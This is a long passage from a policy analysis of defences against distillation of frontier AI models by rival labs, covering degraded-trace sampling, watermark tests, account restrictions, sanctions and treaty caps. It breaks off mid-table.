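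These defences make the model less accurate, slower and harder to follow for honest customers. In a test on GSM8K in *The Distillation Game*, the defence lowered the teacher's accuracy from 87 to 82 percent and made its answers take 2.9 times as long to generate. On MATH, they took almost four times as long. Some reasoning traces degenerated into the word "raiding" repeated, and another just copied out the question. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) argues that measuring the teacher's accuracy is not enough to judge such a defence, because a right answer with garbled reasoning is of limited use to a customer who wants to check it.

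### When the distiller adapts

In the original tests, the student trained on every trace equally, but a real distiller can favor some traces over others. *The Distillation Game* models this as a contest between provider and distiller, where v is the value of a trace for training. The provider's best strategy is to multiply the teacher's probability of writing each trace by exp(−λv), and the distiller's is to multiply the weight of each trace it receives by exp(ηv), where λ and η set how strongly each side acts. Because the exponents have opposite signs, a distiller with a good estimate of v can undo part of what the provider did.

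The researchers let the student give more weight to traces that helped it on other problems, but did not let it ask new questions or rewrite anything. The table shows GSM8K results for antidistillation sampling and for product of experts, a defence proposed in the paper that needs less compute.

| Defence | Teacher's accuracy | Student, equal weights | Student, adapted weights | Generation time |
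|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 57% | 57% | 1.0× |
| Antidistillation sampling | 82% | 34% | 52% | 2.9× |
| Product of experts | 82% | 39% | 49% | 1.6× |

Antidistillation sampling lowered the score of a student that trained on all the data equally by 23 points, but it lowered the adapted student's score by only about 5. On MATH, adapting raised the student's score from 9.0 to 13.5 percent, compared with 15.3 percent with no defence. Distillers with more resources would probably do better, so the paper presents these figures as a lower limit on how much capability leaks.

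Product of experts blends the teacher with a weaker proxy model. It samples tokens in proportion to q(y)^(1−γ) · p(y)^γ, where q is the teacher's distribution, p is the proxy's, and γ is the proxy's weight, set to 0.65 in this test. The traces stay more readable because the defence favours continuations that are plausible under both models. But it works by suppressing text to which the teacher assigns a much higher probability than the proxy does, and customers are often paying for that text.

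Javaheri and colleagues found a second way the defence fails. They argue that a serious distiller would follow fine-tuning on traces with reinforcement learning, and this combination did best in their experiments. Reinforcement learning alone nearly always beat distillation alone, contrary to DeepSeek's result, perhaps because the main teacher in these experiments was a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, far weaker than R1.

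They then applied antidistillation sampling at strengths that cut the teacher's accuracy by 10, 30 and 86 percent of its original value. At the two lower strengths, the student was worse after distillation but almost caught up with an undefended student after reinforcement learning. It also did better than a student trained with reinforcement learning alone, so the spoiled traces still helped. Only the highest strength did lasting damage, essentially because the teacher had become very inaccurate. They judged that providers would probably not accept even a 10 percent loss.

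The students they trained with both methods had 3 billion parameters or fewer, and all the experiments were in mathematics, so the result may not hold for large models or other subjects. A capped state would also find the repair harder, because the draft by Scher and colleagues would require inspectors' approval for reinforcement learning on the scale of Alibaba's.

Newer defences try to avoid obvious damage to the traces. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) describes a defence that alters only the few parts of a trace that influence a student most, so that the distiller has trouble noticing the changes. It also describes an earlier method that trains the model to leave out its self-talk. This would remove words like "wait", which taught the student more than any number did in the multiplication example. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026)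 reports that rewritten traces reduced a student's accuracy on a test of academic knowledge to about 10 percent, close to random guessing. In *The Distillation Game*, however, a defence of this kind made the traces significantly less readable, and the original evaluation did not include a student that picks out the most useful traces.

### Worse answers for suspected distillers

A provider could alter answers only for accounts it suspects of distillation, leaving most customers unaffected. *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that the American agencies' September advisory recommends this. When providers are highly confident that a request is part of a malicious campaign, they should subtly change their responses without telling the user. SecureWorld lists the suggested changes as shallower reasoning, different but correct lines of reasoning, and variations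 in style. Secrecy matters because a distiller who knew about the downgrade would switch to another account.

These changes would probably differ greatly in how much they hinder distillation. A student model can learn from any correct line of reasoning, so substituting one for another should hinder it little. Making the reasoning shallower is more promising, because small students learn badly from traces that skip steps. But this would also hurt a wrongly suspected customer most, since it makes the model worse at hard problems.

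Giving wrong answers more often would have a limited effect where the distiller can check them. If the teacher's accuracy on mathematics problems fell from 80 to 60 percent, a distiller who kept only correct answers would need a third more queries to collect the same number of traces. In fields like law or strategy, which have no automatic check, bad answers are harder to filter out and could do more damage. However, the NSA, CISA and FBI say that the Chinese companies already use "sophisticated quality evaluation frameworks" to detect countermeasures.

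The harm to innocent customers depends on how many the provider flags by mistake. Suppose it has 5 million accounts, of which 25,000 belong to distillers, about as many as Anthropic linked to Alibaba. A detector that catches 90 percent of the distillers and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else would flag 22,500 distillers and almost 50,000 honest customers. If it wrongly flagged only 0.1 percent, about 5,000 honest customers would still get worse answers, and they would make up nearly a fifth of everyone flagged. This is why the agencies' insistence on high confidence matters, but a stricter detector also misses more distillers.

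A customer whose account is closed by mistake can complain, but one who is mistakenly given slightly worse answers may blame the model, pay for more attempts or rely on poor advice without learning why. Heavy users are the most exposed because, as SecureWorld points out, a distillation campaign can look much like a large company's ordinary traffic or a benchmarking project. SecureWorld describes no actual case of wrongful degradation, but victims would have trouble finding out because the degradation is meant to be hard to notice. Now that the advisory is public, any large customer might reasonably wonder whether it is getting the full model.

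Altered answers can also mislead researchers, who may then publish wrong results. If a provider secretly weakened its model's answers during a test for dangerous abilities, the evaluators could conclude that the model was safer than it is. The agencies therefore advise providers to tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about any changes. This protects researchers the provider already knows, but a graduate student sending thousands of similar questions from a new account would look much like a distiller.

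Anthropic said in February that it was developing safeguards to make Claude's outputs less useful for illicit distillation without making them worse for legitimate customers. The published experiments suggest this is hard to do by changing the text alone. It would be easier if the provider could reliably tell distillers from legitimate customers, but then it could refuse to serve the distillers.

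### Watermarks that survive training

Some methods aim to detect distillation or attribute it to someone afterwards, without trying to spoil the student's training. *The Distillation Game* treats them as a separate line of work. Most of the theory comes from watermarking, which researchers first developed to recognise machine-written text.

In a common scheme, published by Kirchenbauer and colleagues in 2023, the provider holds a secret key. At each position, the key and the preceding token or tokens determine a random division of the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens, here in equal numbers. The provider slightly raises the logits of the green tokens, so somewhat more than half the tokens the model writes are green. A reader without the key doesn't notice this because the division changes with the context.

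A student trained on enough of this text picks up the same slight preference. Sander and colleagues named the effect in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024), by analogy with a tracer that remains detectable in whatever absorbs it. To test a suspected student, the provider collects N tokens that the student wrote or predicted and counts the green ones, G. If the student never learned from the watermarked text, each token should be green with a probability of one half, as with a fair coin. The test statistic is

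z = (G − N/2) / (√N / 2)

which measures how far the count lies above one half, in standard deviations. A value above 4.26 would arise by chance about once in 100,000 tests of innocent models.

The stronger the preference, the less text the test needs. If e is the excess above one half, then z = 2e√N, so N = (z/2e)². The table uses the threshold of z = 4.26.

| Share of green tokens | Tokens needed |
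|---|---|
| 60% | about 450 |
| 51% | about 45,000 |
| 50.1% | about 4.5 million |

A watermark in the teacher's own text might resemble the first row, in which case a few paragraphs would be enough to detect it. A student that learned partly from other data could be nearer the last row, and the tester would then need text equivalent to more than 800 of R1's reasoning traces. The tester must also count each combination of context and token only once. The same combination always has the same colour, so a model that kept repeating one green phrase could otherwise produce a false positive.

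Access to the student's weights makes the test much stronger. The tester can feed the student watermarked text and check which token it predicts next, focusing on contexts where it would have learned the preference. This way, Sander and colleagues could detect training on watermarked text with a false-alarm rate below 1 in 100,000, even when only 5 percent of the student's fine-tuning text carried the watermark. Chinese developers have published many of their models' weights, so an American provider could run this test without permission.

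But a distiller can also weaken the evidence. Javaheri and colleagues note that subtle patterns in generated text often break when somebody rephrases it. Mixing in other data dilutes the preference. A negative result is therefore weak evidence that a developer did not distil the teacher.

A positive result doesn't prove that a developer broke the rules, because a student model could have absorbed a faint watermark from chatbot answers in its pretraining text. The provider could use a different key for each suspicious account, so that a match would point to the text sent to that account. But testing more keys makes a false match more likely. With 25,000 keys, the threshold for z would have to rise from 4.26 to about 6.1 to keep the overall false-alarm rate the same, and the test would need about twice as much text.

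### What proof could do for an inspector

An inspector enforcing a training-run cap could use the watermark test to check a developer's claims about its data. This would help most under a rule that counts the teacher's training computation. A strong match with a foreign provider's key would contradict a laboratory's claim that it had used only its own data. The sentence-tracing method of Liu and colleagues needs no watermark, but it measures only resemblance and has no comparable known false-alarm rate.

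The inspector would need a key that both sides could trust. A company that chose its key after seeing the student could try many keys until one matched by chance, so providers would have to deposit their keys, or sealed commitments to them, before the student existed. A treaty body could then run the tests itself, and rival states would not have to take an American company's word.

Proof of distillation would matter only if the agreement attached consequences to it. A small distillation run breaks none of the training limits in the draft by Scher and colleagues, so proving that one took place would not prove a violation. A treaty that required developers to declare their teacher models could punish false declarations, and the risk of exposure might deter companies that want to sell or publish their models. This requirement would have less effect on a state that kept its student model secret,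 because inspectors would have nothing to test.

The test also finds a match only after the student has been trained, too late to take the ability back. If the student's weights are public, other developers may already have trained on its outputs. The test wouldn't work for most students of open-weight teachers either, because providers usually add the watermark while the model is generating text, and anyone who runs a downloaded model can leave that step out.

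## Restricting who can query the model

A provider can try to keep distillers out with contracts, regional bans, identity checks and traffic monitoring, or by selling only to customers it has chosen, and governments can add penalties. If these measures worked, the provider would not need to degrade or watermark its answers. But they are harder to enforce because a useful training set is tiny compared with the amount of output a large provider sells.

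### How little a distiller needs

To see how tiny this is, suppose a provider's models write a trillion tokens a day, or 90 trillion over the 90 days a distiller spends collecting answers.

| Training set | Tokens | Share of the provider's output |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 traces of the average length in DeepSeek's set | 5.4 million | 1 in 17 million |
| DeepSeek's full set of about 800,000 samples | 4.3 billion | 1 in 21,000 |
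| Lambert's upper estimate for the Moonshot and MiniMax campaigns | 400 billion | 1 in 225 |

If the provider's models generate ten times as much text, each share is ten times smaller. DeepSeek's set averages about 9,000 answers a day. Spread over 1,000 accounts, that is nine per account, as many as any office worker might ask for. A provider that tracks only volume will therefore catch only the largest or clumsiest campaigns, so it also has to look at who its customers are, what they ask and what their accounts have in common.

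### Terms of service and regional bans

The weakest restriction is a clause in the contract. According to AsiaOne, OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's forbid training competing systems without permission. These clauses deter companies that a provider could sue, but they did not deter the operators of the Chinese campaigns, whom American courts could not easily reach. The clauses don't affect most customers, though academics who distil commercial models depend on providers choosing not to enforce them.

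Anthropic's ban on sales in China, which also covers Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, stops a Chinese laboratory from opening an account in its own name. But the laboratories that Anthropic accused got round the ban through resellers. A reseller holds accounts in places where the provider does business and forwards its customers' requests through them, so the provider sees only the reseller's account. The NSA, CISA and FBI describe a grey market of these services, known as "transfer stations", and say some services that offer many companies' models through one interface automatically obscure data about the user. Chinese companies also cut their costs by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams of developers.

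The ban helps create the reseller market that distillers use to get around it. People in China who only want to use Claude also have to go through resellers, and their requests make the distillers' traffic harder to detect. These users have to trust the reseller with whatever they type.

Distillers can get some text without anyone sending a suspicious query. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, singles out buying other people's conversations as a route that remains hard to block. The original customer may have had an honest reason for every question and sold the record afterwards, so no check on accounts would catch this.

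### Identity checks

Wildeford and Bearman, in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, want AI companies to verify the identities of API customers, especially those who buy in bulk, much as banks do to prevent money laundering. In February Anthropic said it had tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that people most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts.

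Identity checks make it expensive to run thousands of accounts. If a reseller had to pay $100 for each verified identity it borrowed, replacing the roughly 24,000 accounts in Anthropic's February disclosure would cost $2.4 million. That is a lot of money for a small reseller, but not for a company the size of Alibaba. A reseller with a real business and a genuine company account might pass the checks anyway.

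Vetting customers means more paperwork, longer delays and less privacy for honest ones, and the burden is heaviest for students and small developers. A provider could spare them by checking only heavy users, but a distiller could then split its queries among accounts that stay below the threshold. If the threshold were a million tokens a day, 48 accounts could stay just under it and still collect DeepSeek's entire set in 90 days.

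### Spotting accounts that work together

Accounts that look harmless individually can look suspicious as a group. Anthropic noticed that DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods, sent identical patterns of requests and coordinated their timing. The American agencies suggest watching for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, subscriptions that generate far more traffic than expected for their price, and accounts with the throughput of a large enterprise.

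For much of 2026, restricting access seemed to be failing. Resellers replaced banned accounts within hours, and the exchanges that Anthropic linked to Moonshot rose from 3.4 million in its February count to more than 23 million in September, according to *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026). In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99 percent. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) specifies that this figure refers to reasoning tokens.

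According to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), the new system prevents customers from editing a conversation's history, which distillers had done to get at hidden reasoning, and keeps older models from reading the reasoning of newer ones. It also uses a two-stage detector to look for attempts to extract reasoning in bulk. Accounts that keep trying face tighter limits, charges for blocked requests and finally a ban. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article by 许 on a Chinese financial news site, reports that Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after they began an attack.

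There are signs that safeguards against distillation have slowed Chinese developers. Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November but missed the date. One person familiar with the matter blamed increasingly effective safeguards for part of the delay, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). A person familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that safeguards had slowed its work as well. This is the first public evidence of what happens to these companies when they lose access to a teacher model, and it suggests that they did depend on American models to some degree. But the sources are anonymous and did not estimate how much of the delay the safeguards caused. Z.AI also released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, in the meantime, which it says performs as well as models three or four times its size.

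Even after a 99 percent cut, 4 billion of Lambert's 400 billion tokens would remain, nearly as many as DeepSeek used to train all six of its students. The true cut may also be smaller if some extraction went unnoticed. A distiller who loses access to the full reasoning can still collect summaries. 许 reports that in Anthropic's tests, a student trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, while one trained on summarised reasoning scored 71.8 percent.

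Anthropic says its detector wrongly flags fewer than 0.1 percent of cases. If "cases" means requests, and honest customers send 100 million requests a day, the detector could wrongly block up to 100,000 of them. Since 24 September, customers have had to pay for blocked requests. Anthropic also warns developers that they may have to adjust software that rewrites earlier turns of a conversation, for example to shorten it.

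Wrongful bans are harder to count. Anthropic (2026) banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025 for violations of all kinds. It received 52,000 appeals and reversed 1,700 bans, or 3.3 percent of those appealed. If the same share of all bans were mistaken, the total would be about 47,000. The real number is probably lower, because people banned by mistake have more reason to appeal, but many of them may not have done so.

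Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with hidden safeguards that altered its answers to suspected distillers, and researchers objected that this could distort their evaluations, WinBuzzer (2026) reported. In June the company apologised and began openly routing such requests to an older model. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), it said that hidden safeguards are quicker to deploy because nobody can probe them, but called the choice "the wrong tradeoff". Three months later the American agencies recommended much the same practice to the whole industry.

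### Sharing warning signs

A campaign that splits its requests among three model companies, two clouds and a reseller may look ordinary to each of them. The agencies therefore want model companies, cloud platforms and API resellers to compare what they see. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum by early April, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026). In October, members of both parties in Congress proposed a bill under which NIST, the federal standards institute, would develop guidance on distillation attacks (Johnson, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, 2026).

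If AI companies share information about the customers they flag, customers' data may pass between competitors, and a customer whom one company wrongly flags could lose access to every leading model at once.

The sharing arrangement has not so far stopped distillers from moving to another teacher. Constantin, citing Reuters, writes that Moonshot began distilling Google's and Meta's models after OpenAI and Anthropic made theirs harder to copy. Google takes part in the arrangement, so if the report is right, taking part was not enough to protect a model.

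Companies have a financial incentive not to restrict access, because distillers are paying customers. Anthropic says it has given up meaningful revenue by refusing trillions of tokens' worth of their requests. A competitor that doesn't restrict access keeps such revenue and may attract the customers Anthropic refuses, so Anthropic has urged other providers to adopt similar defences.

### Penalties and the state of US policy

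American law offers few easy ways to punish a foreign distiller. Prosecutors could bring computer-fraud charges over the false accounts, but the suspects are in China. Trade-secret law requires proof that particular outputs gave a rival model its abilities, and *美国加速立法应对'对抗性蒸馏'* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网, points out that such proof is difficult to obtain.

The White House set out its policy in NSTM-4, the memorandum that Kratsios sent to federal agencies on 23 April 2026. The administration promises to share intelligence about the campaigns with American companies and asks government and industry to develop common defences. It also says it will explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable, but the memorandum itself imposes no penalty.

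Congress is considering a stronger measure, the Deterring American AI Model Attacks Act (H.R. 8283), which several accounts call the "Theft Act". It would use export controls and sanctions against foreign distillers and publish a list of them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 22 April. The 虎嗅网 article says the whole House had passed it by July, but this seems mistaken, since later accounts mention only the committee's approval. In mid-November, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging the government to pass the act and sanction the laboratories.

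Critics worry that the bill relies too heavily on terms-of-service violations to identify offenders, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026). These terms are private contracts that differ between companies and can change at any time, so a company could in effect rewrite the grounds for a federal sanction. The list of attackers might also rest on the accusers' own disclosures. The proposed changes would require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction, publish a summary of the evidence for each accusation, and explicitly protect open-source and safety research.

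The administration can act without a new law. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* proposes three steps, each with clear conditions for reversing it:

1. The Commerce Department adds DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax to its Entity List, so that anyone supplying them with goods or technology under US export rules needs a licence, which it would normally refuse.
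2. The president declares an emergency over the theft of AI capabilities, bars American cloud companies from renting the laboratories computing power for training, and sanctions individual researchers and resellers.
3. If the laboratories persist, the government freezes them out of the American financial system, along with the companies they own.

Wildeford and Bearman also favour using the Entity List, together with a 2022 law against the theft of American trade secrets. That law covers anyone who gives a thief significant support, which could include resellers. They concede that treating a model's outputs as trade secrets would be a new interpretation of the law.

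None of this had happened by mid-October, when Zhou wrote that the government had put no company on the Entity List over distillation. David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, had suggested that companies' own defences reduce the need for the government to step in. The Senate's draft defence bill would bar the Pentagon from using models by ten Chinese developers, and models distilled from them. This would reduce what distillers can earn, but not their access to American teacher models.

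One case suggests that putting a company on the Entity List achieves little by itself. The Commerce Department listed Zhipu, now called Z.AI, in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military, but the security agencies say that by mid-2026 it had distilled billions of tokens from American models. The case is an imperfect test, because the government did not list Z.AI for distillation and never offered to remove it if it stopped distilling. Still, it shows that a company can lose legal access to American chips and continue to get answers from American models. Just Security notes that listed Chinese companies have set up new subsidiaries within weeks to carry on the restricted business.

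A licensing rule that the US government imposed for other reasons may be a more effective penalty. Since 19 November, data centres outside the United States have needed a licence to supply Chinese AI companies with more than a set amount of computing power from advanced American chips. Distillers still need chips to train the student model, and chips are easier to withhold than a model's answers. Moonshot rents foreign computing power to train its models, and people familiar with the company expect the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses that access entirely.

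### Talks with Beijing

Only the Chinese government can easily act against a laboratory in China or a reseller's Chinese customers. At the July talks in Chengdu, it made only a vague offer to act against intellectual property theft.

Beijing has been more combative in public. That same month, the state-run China Daily carried a warning headlined *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026). Martindale reported that in September Beijing threatened "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese AI models. Just Security's article treats retaliation as a serious risk. American AI companies have little business in China to lose, but the United States depends on China for heavy rare earths, which Beijing has restricted before.

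Trump and Xi were friendly at the APEC summit in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November but left their disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on AI safety, while Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI (EconoTimes, 2026, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*). Trump also vowed to resist "globalist" efforts to regulate the technology (Castillo and Kurtenbach, 2026, *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics*). An agreement to police distillation, let alone cap training, seems a long way off under this administration.

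### Selling to a few customers, or to none

The strongest restriction is not to sell the model openly. A provider that sells only to a few dozen known companies can check each one, put limits in the contract and call a customer about odd requests. If the provider lets only its own staff use the model, outsiders can get the model's answers only through a leak, a break-in or whatever the company publishes.

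Anthropic limited its Mythos models to selected customers but sold Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public, which allows a rough comparison. The agencies list Fable 5 among the models that Moonshot distilled, but they list no Mythos model for DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax or StepFun. Anthropic said in its September report that only one of the misuse cases it described, a distillation case, involved a Fable or Mythos-class model. This evidence is consistent with limited release protecting models from distillation, though distillers had less reason to target Mythos once they could query Fable.

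Restricting access protects a model only until the provider releases it widely. Fable 5 was on sale by early June, and in July Kratsios accused Moonshot of having distilled it to build Kimi K3. An unreleased model can also be distilled indirectly. Many companies distil their unreleased models into cheaper public ones, and anyone who distils the public model gets some of the unreleased model's capability.

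Honest users lose most under this restriction, because those the provider doesn't choose as customers can't use the model at all. Small companies and universities are the least likely to be chosen. The provider also gives up most of its potential revenue, which it needs to pay for the next model.

### Harder to control than chips

Lambert holds that distillation is far harder to restrict than chips. Only a few companies make advanced chips, each chip has to be physically moved across a border, and training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of them. A model's answers are meant to leave the provider's servers, millions of customers receive them, and anyone can copy them for free. Once a laboratory has bought a good reasoning trace, every developer in the country can use it indefinitely, whereas smuggling a chip provides only that one chip.

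Anthropic, Wildeford and Bearman, and Just Security's article argue that coordinated action can still make distillation much more expensive. A simple condition shows where they agree. A laboratory has reason to distil if

B > c + pF

where B is the value of the extracted text, c is the cost of obtaining it, p is the chance of punishment and F is the size of the punishment. Detection and identity checks raise c. Sharing warning signs raises p, because it makes it easier to trace a campaign to a company. Sanctions raise F. Just Security's complaint is that companies have worked only on c, while pF has stayed close to zero, so laboratories keep looking for new ways in.

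Toner warns that restricting access could hurt a provider's business. Providers make money by answering queries, and every check that slows a distiller also slows some customers, who can move to a competitor. Those competitors include Chinese open-weight models, so an American provider that makes its API too unpleasant to use could help the companies it wants to hold back.

Lambert seems right that access restrictions can't stop the flow entirely, but Anthropic's October results suggest they can reduce it a great deal. Which matters more depends on the distiller. A company in Moonshot's position wants large amounts of fresh text from the newest model for every release, so losing 90 percent of it is a real setback. A state under a training-run cap might be content with a few billion tokens and could take a year to collect them. It would also value them more, because its own developers would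 have fewer other ways to improve their models, and it would worry less about sanctions if its rivals had already imposed most of them. Wildeford and Bearman admit that nobody knows how much ability these campaigns transfer, so B is uncertain in every case.

### If a treaty required providers to police access

Each American company decides how strictly to guard its models and bears the cost itself. A treaty could require the teacher model's home country to enforce the same standard on all of them. Its government could license providers, require identity checks above a certain query volume, make companies keep query records and prosecute resellers operating there. Strict companies would then no longer lose business to lax domestic competitors, and Moonshot would have gained nothing by switching from Claude to Google's and Meta's models.

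The capped state's obligations would matter even more. Its government can close a reseller or search a laboratory far more easily than Anthropic can detect either from abroad. If the treaty also gave inspectors access to both sides' records, they could compare a provider's logs with a laboratory's training data. A few billion tokens of matching text would be very strong evidence that the laboratory had trained on the model's outputs, and the laboratory could no longer rely on the provider not knowing who its customers are.

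Such a treaty would have to ban training on the outputs of any model above a certain size. Defining the offence as intellectual property theft or a breach of terms of service would not be enough, because a provider could sell the capped state a licence to distil.

Ordinary use would remain a problem. Suppose a million engineers in the capped state each received 100,000 tokens a day from a foreign model for legitimate work. Together they would receive 100 billion tokens a day, 23 times the size of DeepSeek's set. A laboratory that collected a set the size of DeepSeek's over 90 days would account for about one token in 2,100, and its requests would be scattered among legitimate ones from the same country. Some of the answers to those legitimate requests would also be good training data.

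Cutting the capped state off completely would remove this cover. But a state that gives up training large models has good reason to ask for access to other countries' models in return, and might refuse to sign without it. Negotiators could make continued access conditional on compliance, so that a laboratory caught distilling would put its whole country's access at risk. This threat would work only if every state with a comparable model had joined the agreement, since otherwise the capped state could buy access elsewhere.

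## What a capped state could still do without foreign APIs

Even if the restrictions cut off all access to closed foreign models, developers in the capped state would still have open-weight models, published collections of reasoning traces, answers they had saved earlier and their own older models. A cap would not remove these, because it limits how much computation a state may use to train a model, not which models it may run.

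### What would remain

Open-weight models would be by far the most valuable of these. Epoch AI estimates that the leading ones released between May 2025 and January 2026 each took about 4 to 6 × 10²⁴ operations to train, which is four to six times the limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues. A state under that limit could not train such a model but could download one within hours, and often it could use the model directly without needing distillation.

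Distillation would still help a capped state build smaller, cheaper models or combine the strengths of several. The same downloaded model could serve as both base model and teacher. The state's developers could read every logit, so they could use the token-by-token correction that a text-only API prevents. No provider would see their queries or be able to degrade the answers. Lambert suggests in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that open models may also be easier to distil because developers can modify them.

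The largest open models need a lot of hardware. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte per parameter, it would take up 1,400 gigabytes, slightly more than the combined memory of the sixteen H100s that the draft exempts from monitoring. Amazon's Ergo, with 1.1 trillion parameters, would just fit in that memory at one byte per parameter.

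Fine-tuning needs far more memory, about 16 bytes per parameter. Ergo would need around 220 H100s, which would have to be in a declared facility. The run itself might not need approval, though. Ergo uses 55 billion parameters for each token, so the state could train it on about 30 billion tokens, seven times the size of DeepSeek's set, before reaching the monitoring threshold. These are rough calculations, and memory-saving methods such as LoRA would cut the number of chips considerably.

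Published traces would also remain available. Besides the million-trace collections from Chinese models, Lambert lists OpenThoughts 3, a later version of the dataset that began with R1's solutions, and notes that Olmo 3's training recipe included OpenThoughts data. Some published traces come from closed models. In *TraceForge*, Wang (2026) trained a small Qwen model on 5,000 examples from published coding sessions of Claude Fable 5, and trained another copy on responses to the same prompts from Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max, whose terms permit this. The copy trained on Fable's output solved 64.6 and 52.4 percent of the problems on two programming tests, and the copy trained on Qwen3.8-Max's output solved 47.0 and 24.6 percent.

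This suggests that a few thousand published traces from a closed model can be more useful than new ones from a permitted teacher. But Wang trained each student only once, and the scores varied widely during training. At one earlier checkpoint, the student taught by Qwen led by ten points on the first test.

Answers that developers had already saved from foreign APIs would keep much of their value, since a correct solution stays correct. A laboratory could train its next model on them, which would delay the effect of closing the APIs. Lambert (2026) recounts in *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents* that an American export restriction effectively banned Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and that Z.AI released GLM-5.2 soon afterwards. Z.AI must have done most of the training before the ban, so the release is not evidence that it could manage without American models.

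The state's own older models would matter most if the state had been near the frontier when it accepted the cap. It could then distill the skills of a reasoning model trained before the cap into later base models with little compute, as Thinking Machines Lab's experiments showed. A state without such a model would have to start from one developed by someone else.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

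Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured each open model's lag from the date when a publicly available closed model first reached its score on a broad index of AI progress. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

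Other measures give longer lags. In October, Barry's analysis for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that the best open-weight model for cybersecurity, Z.AI's GLM-5.3, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

Part of the difference comes from when the lag was measured. Kimi's lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grew to 93 days only because no better open model appeared. An average avoids this problem, and Epoch AI puts the average lag since January at four months on its general index.

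The measured lag also depends on the test. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that the model scored 55 on another index by the company whose scores Raschka used, second to Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of Fable 5.1 at 53. Opus 5.5 came out in September, so Kimi's open weights were only one to two months behind on that index when they were released. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot train on.

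The lag can also be greater on longer tasks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2 this summer. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the model was four months behind the frontier on short cybersecurity tasks and nearly seven months behind on a simulated attack with 32 steps. AISI regards the longer test as weaker evidence because it used few such simulations.

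Cybersecurity skills may also lag because distillers can't get the right training text. In tests by AISI and its American counterpart, Kimi K3 averaged 32.2 percent on a benchmark of attacks on the Chrome browser's software, compared with 76.2 percent for the leading American models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* points out that Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking questions, so a dataset of Claude's answers would contain little on the subject. The testers had switched off the American models' filters, so they measured abilities that ordinary customers can't use.

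All these measures compare open models with closed models that the public or selected testers can use. As Raschka notes, the companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Three months is therefore probably the low end of the lag for a state that relied on open weights, especially on long tasks.

### Under a one-sided cap

If foreign developers kept releasing open weights, a one-sided cap would have a limited effect on the capabilities available to the capped state. The state's lag would stay at around three months, plus the time it needed to adapt each new model, but its progress would depend on decisions made abroad.

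The effect of a cap also depends on which state accepts it. If only the United States did, its developers could keep downloading Chinese models. If only China did, its laboratories could no longer train successors to Kimi and GLM, and everyone, including China, would lose the best source of open weights. The best substitute from outside China would be something like Ergo, which is six months behind.

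The supply could stop for other reasons. In July The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) reported that the Chinese authorities had discussed limiting foreign access with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI. Xi Jinping publicly encouraged open-source AI later that month, but also called for "security and controllability", and Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, concludes that Beijing has not decided how to balance openness and control. If Beijing did restrict access, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, foreign users' existing products would keep working but fall behind.

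A simple formula gives a rough idea of how fast. If L₀ is the lag when releases stop and r is the state's own rate of progress as a share of the foreign frontier's, the lag after t months is

L(t) = L₀ + (1 − r)t

The table starts from a lag of three months. These are projections from simple assumptions, not published forecasts.

| State's own rate of progress (r) | Lag after one year | Lag after two years |
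|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 months | 27 months |
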